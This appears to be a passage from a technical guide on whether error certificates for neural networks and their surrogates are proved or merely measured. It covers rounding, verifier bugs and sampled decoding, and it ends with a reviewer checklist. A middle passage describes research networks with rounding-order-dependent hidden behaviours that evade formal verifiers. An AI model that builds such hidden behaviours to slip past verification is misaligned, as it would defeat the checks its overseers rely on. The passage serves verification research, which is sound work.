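In papers and tools, "certificate" can mean a proof, a record of measurements or a mixture of the two, and the reported ε can look the same in each case. A reviewer should therefore find out whether ε was proved, measured or both before looking at margins or coverage.

### A measured maximum in place of a bound

For each of TinyLlama's 22 surrogate blocks, *BlockCert* records the largest error over the tokens in its test prompts. The default set has four short prompts totaling 90 tokens, and a harder set has ten totaling 251. The paper calls the result "empirical local soundness" and states that it gives no guarantee for unseen inputs, so a reader who used the figure as ε would be misreading the paper. The errors are also distances between hidden states, not between logits.

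Each surrogate in these experiments has the same architecture as the original and a copy of its weights, so it is no simpler than the original. The errors come only from numerical differences between two programs that compute the same function. Small errors are therefore expected, and they don't indicate how large a simplified surrogate's errors would be.

Each certificate also contains hashes, which are fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. A small program recomputes the errors and compares the hashes, so anyone can confirm that the figures belong to those weights and prompts. But recomputing the maximum error over 251 tokens can't show that the error won't exceed that maximum on other tokens. Proved certificates would benefit from hashes too, because a proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another.

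*BlockCert* includes a theorem, checked in Lean, that bounds the assembled model's error by adding up the block errors, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks, as in the earlier 32-layer example. The theorem requires each block's error bound to hold for every input, but the experiments supply only measured maxima, and the Lean check doesn't cover whether these meet the requirement. Even with proved errors of the same size, the bound would probably be too large to be useful. The five blocks in the paper's analysis have Lipschitz bounds between 160,000 and 600,000. If all 22 blocks were similar, the first block's error of 0.002 alone would add more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the final bound, while the largest error measured in the assembled model was about 2.1.

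Comparing a paper's reported figures can reveal a problem without rerunning the experiment. *BlockCert* lists 0.0066 and 0.024 as the worst errors for blocks 5 and 15, but elsewhere gives nearly the same numbers as the mean errors for those blocks. A maximum can equal a mean only if all the errors are the same size. On the harder prompts, 95.5% of tokens had an error of at most 0.01 at block 15. If the mean over tokens was 0.0238, the other 4.5% must have averaged at least 0.3, over ten times the worst error listed for that block.

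An otherwise rigorous proof can also rely on sampling. Zhang and colleagues certify attention targets in a network's first layer with an exact formula. For later layers, they replace everything before the layer with a linear approximation and need to bound the approximation's error over all allowed perturbations. They estimate this bound by multiplying the largest error at 30 sampled points by a safety factor. In GPT-2, the perturbations have 6,144 coordinates, so the box that contains them has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners.

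An earlier draft applied a factor of 1.5 to a similar estimate for GPT-2's next-token predictions. An attack then changed the prediction on two certified samples. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which removed both false certificates and lowered the certified share at the largest perturbation from 54% to 40%. They report no counterexamples in 450 tests with the final settings. But these tests include the samples that prompted the change, so they aren't independent evidence that 2 is enough.

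They also compare the sampled estimate with a proved limit on a small transformer, where the estimate never exceeds 1.33% of the limit. If the estimate is right, the proved limit is loose by a factor of at least 75. The comparison doesn't support the estimate, because an estimate that was far too small would also fall below the limit. The fully analytical results are those for first-layer attention targets, including the comparisons with CROWN described earlier, and an analysis of individual heads in a very small network. The results for later layers and final outputs depend on sampling.

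Even large random tests can miss faults. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the weights of small networks for tasks such as validating card numbers, and the researchers then proved most of the networks exact. They also altered single weights to see which checks would detect the changes. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong, while the proofs caught all 567.

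Lipschitz constants need the same scrutiny, because the power iteration in *T3C* can underestimate a matrix's norm. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above:

1. Start with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never less than the norm we want.
2. Replace the matrix M with M′M, which squares the norm we want.
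3. Take the new matrix's Frobenius norm, then its square root. This is a tighter upper limit.
4. Repeat, taking one more square root each time.

For diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, the successive upper bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid, provided the program accounts for rounding error, as Murray's does.

### A domain smaller than the claim

A proof may be correct but cover fewer inputs than its users assume. *BlockCert*'s composition theorem needs Lipschitz constants that hold for every input, but the constants the paper reports for the MLP part of each block hold only on a ball of radius 1. The assembled surrogate's activations differ from the original's by up to 2.1, so if the ball is centred on the original's activations, the surrogate's can lie outside it.

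Any layer-by-layer proof can have a gap if the surrogate's inputs fall outside the range where an error bound was proved. Suppose a polynomial replaces an activation function, with an error bound proved for inputs between −3 and 3. If the original network's input to that layer is 2.9 and earlier errors add 0.2, the surrogate's input is 3.1, so the bound no longer applies. Computing a range at each layer that contains both networks' activations, then proving the next layer's bound on that range, closes the gap.

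For each of their certificates, Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the conditions and suggest a check that takes little compute. Their network for shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer, with no sign of an error. It had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. A program that flags every output of 4,096 would catch the failure.

A "best" figure can be a sign of the selection bias described earlier, in which researchers choose the surrogate, ε or the examples to report after seeing the test inputs. *BlockCert* reports a best activation coverage (the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01) of 97.2% for block 5 on the harder prompts, where the mean was 95.0%. Testing on a fresh sample of inputs corrects this bias.

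### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. Let ρ be a limit on how far rounding moves any of the true network's logits, and σ the same for the surrogate. The logits that the two programs compute then differ by at most ε + ρ + σ, so the test becomes

computed surrogate margin > 2(ε + ρ + σ).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a way to calculate ρ for a network with ReLU activations in float32, the usual 32-bit format. Let rₗ be a list of limits on the rounding error of each neuron in layer l, with r₀ = 0. Then

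rₗ = |Wₗ|·rₗ₋₁ + γ·(|Wₗ|·(|hₗ₋₁| + rₗ₋₁) + |bₗ|),

where W and b are the layer's weights and biases, h the exact activations entering it, and the bars make every entry positive. The first term carries forward the errors from earlier layers. The second limits the new errors from multiplying and adding. Its factor is γ = nu/(1 − nu), where n is the number of inputs to a neuron plus one for the bias, and u = 2⁻²⁴ is the largest relative error of a single rounding. ReLU needs no term, since it involves no rounding and can't enlarge an error. The largest entry for the final layer is ρ.

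For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, γ is about 0.00006. If the absolute values of the terms in its sum add up to 50, the new rounding error is at most 0.003. In float16, where u is 2⁻¹¹, γ is 0.96 and the limit is 48, so almost no predictions would be certified.

One of the *Spec2Weights* examples is a network that calculates income tax. In exact arithmetic, it is within 2.1 cents of the right answer for every income up to $2 million. Including the bound on rounding error raises the guaranteed maximum error to $1.90. When the network was run on every whole-dollar income, the largest error was 18 cents.

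A layer can also involve no rounding. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so if a layer's weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum never add up to more than 2²⁴, float32 computes the sums exactly in any order of addition. The same holds for suitable binary fractions. Most of the networks in *Spec2Weights* meet this condition because the language model chose simple weights, but trained networks rarely would.

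Several common settings break the assumptions behind both results:

| Setting | What changes |
|---|---|
| TF32 matrix units | The hardware shortens the numbers before multiplying them |
| Automatic 16-bit conversion ("autocast") | Some layers run in float16 or bfloat16 |
| Fast-math compilation | The compiler may rearrange sums into lower precision |
| Winograd or FFT convolution | The program calculates different intermediate values |
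| Flush-to-zero | The hardware replaces extremely small numbers with zero |

A network that finds distances in a maze was exact for over a million steps in float32, but gave wrong answers from step 684 in float16 and from step 88 in bfloat16. The fix is to switch off these lower-precision settings or derive a new bound for the arithmetic in use.

For ordinary float32 networks, rounding is usually a small part of the error. Murray tested a robustness certifier that assumes exact arithmetic on three normally trained image classifiers and found false certificates only for perturbations smaller than about 0.000002. He then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in an MNIST classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, but in float32 the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy stayed at 98.3% and the certifier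 still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates.

Murray's corrected test requires the margin to cover the rounding error on the original image plus the rounding error on any perturbed image. This lowered the certified share from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the perturbation. He recovered about half of the CIFAR-10 loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic. The rounding error on an image is at most the measured difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit runs plus a proved limit on the 64-bit error. The measurement is valid because it is made on the same image that the certificate is issued for.

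The order of operations also matters. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neurons that detect such differences and make a digit classifier give wrong answers. On the same graphics card and software, one of their networks was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

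Each of the eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed at least two of the four hidden behaviours. One of them, β-CROWN, is a component of the α,β-CROWN tool that Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits. Their certificates therefore also need a rounding bound before they apply to deployed networks.

Szász and colleagues conclude that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software, such as a fixed order of operations. The rounding bound above needs weaker assumptions, because it holds for every order if the precision is known. Their hardest detector adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts 2²⁴. The exact total is 512, but some orders give 0. The rounding bound for this sum is about 1,028, so the guaranteed range includes 0 and a verifier using it would have to consider the hidden behaviour. However, the range is wide even when the actual rounding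 error is tiny.

### Mistakes in the certifier

The program that checks a certificate can be wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted the results of two neural network verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general program verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. Most of their mistakes were false alarms, which reduce coverage but not safety. One tool, PeSCo, made the dangerous mistake of accepting false properties. In one configuration, 27 of the 46 properties it reported as true were false.

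Formally verifying the certifier's code removes some of this risk. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about programs. It calculates Lipschitz bounds once for each network and then tests each output's margin, using exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own arithmetic. This certifier approved Murray's altered networks. Its code met its specification, but the specification was for a network running in exact arithmetic.

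Murray checked his corrected theory with the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It gives the same results as Tobler and colleagues' program on three networks, which is good evidence that it is correct but not a proof.

*TorchLean* reduces how much code a reviewer has to trust. An outside solver can find the bounds by any method, and Lean checks them against its own definition of the network. A mistake in the solver can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem. *TorchLean* also runs and verifies the same description of the network, which avoids certifying a faulty copy. The reviewer still has to compare that description with the deployed software.

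A reviewer can test any checker by giving it a case that should fail, such as a surrogate with one wrong weight or a network with Murray's large biases. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate he had found.

### Sampled text

An argmax certificate covers greedy decoding. But language models often sample each token according to its probability, and then certified agreement on the top token doesn't guarantee that the network and its surrogate generate the same text.

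The error bound still limits the softmax probability of each token k, with f for the true logits and g for the surrogate's as before:

1. Since fₖ is within ε of gₖ, the numerator, exp(fₖ), differs from exp(gₖ) by a factor between exp(−ε) and exp(ε).
2. Every term in the denominator changes by a factor in the same range, so their sum does too.
3. The probability therefore changes by a factor between exp(−2ε) and exp(2ε).

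If the model divides its logits by a temperature T before softmax, 2ε becomes 2ε/T. At ε = 0.1 and T = 1, no probability changes by more than a factor of 1.22. But the probability of a particular 100-token text is a product of 100 such probabilities, so it could change by a factor of up to exp(20), or nearly 500 million.

The three-class example from the start, with logits (4.1, 2.7, 0.3), passes the test for ε = 0.6. The surrogate gives the top class a probability of 79%, but the true network's probability could be from 53% to 93%, so sampling from the true network could produce another class nearly half the time.

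The two sets of probabilities differ by at most tanh(ε/2), or about ε/2, in total variation. Coordinating the random choices can therefore make the networks pick the same token at a given step with probability at least 1 − ε/2. At ε = 0.1, this guarantees a match on only 0.6% of 100-token texts. Guaranteeing a match on 90% would require an ε of about 0.002.

One can instead certify a particular sampled text by fixing the randomness, though the certificate then holds only for that noise. Sampling from softmax is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each logit (after dividing by any temperature) and taking the argmax. If both networks receive the same noise, it cancels in the difference between their logits, so the 2ε test applies to the noisy margin.

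Many systems sample only from the k most probable tokens. If those tokens differ between the two networks, a token can have a positive probability in one and zero in the other, and the factor of exp(2ε) no longer holds. Ruling this out requires the k-th largest logit to exceed the next by more than 2ε.

### A checklist for reviewers

Accept a claimed certificate only if the answer to every question is yes.

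1. Does it identify the exact weights of both networks, preferably by hash, and describe what the surrogate leaves out?
2. Does a proof establish ε, and every constant used to derive it, for all inputs in the domain? If any of them comes from a sample, treat the result as a measurement, whatever the safety factor.
3. Does the bound apply to every logit that could win, with the right threshold for its form?
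4. Does the software check that each input is in the domain, and does each layer's bound cover the activations that both networks can produce?
5. Does the coverage figure come from a fresh sample of a stated distribution?
6. Does the threshold allow for rounding in the number format and hardware settings in use?
7. Does an independent checker accept the certificate and reject a deliberately broken one?
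8. Does the deployed system use the argmax? If it samples, does the certificate bound the probabilities or fix the randomness?
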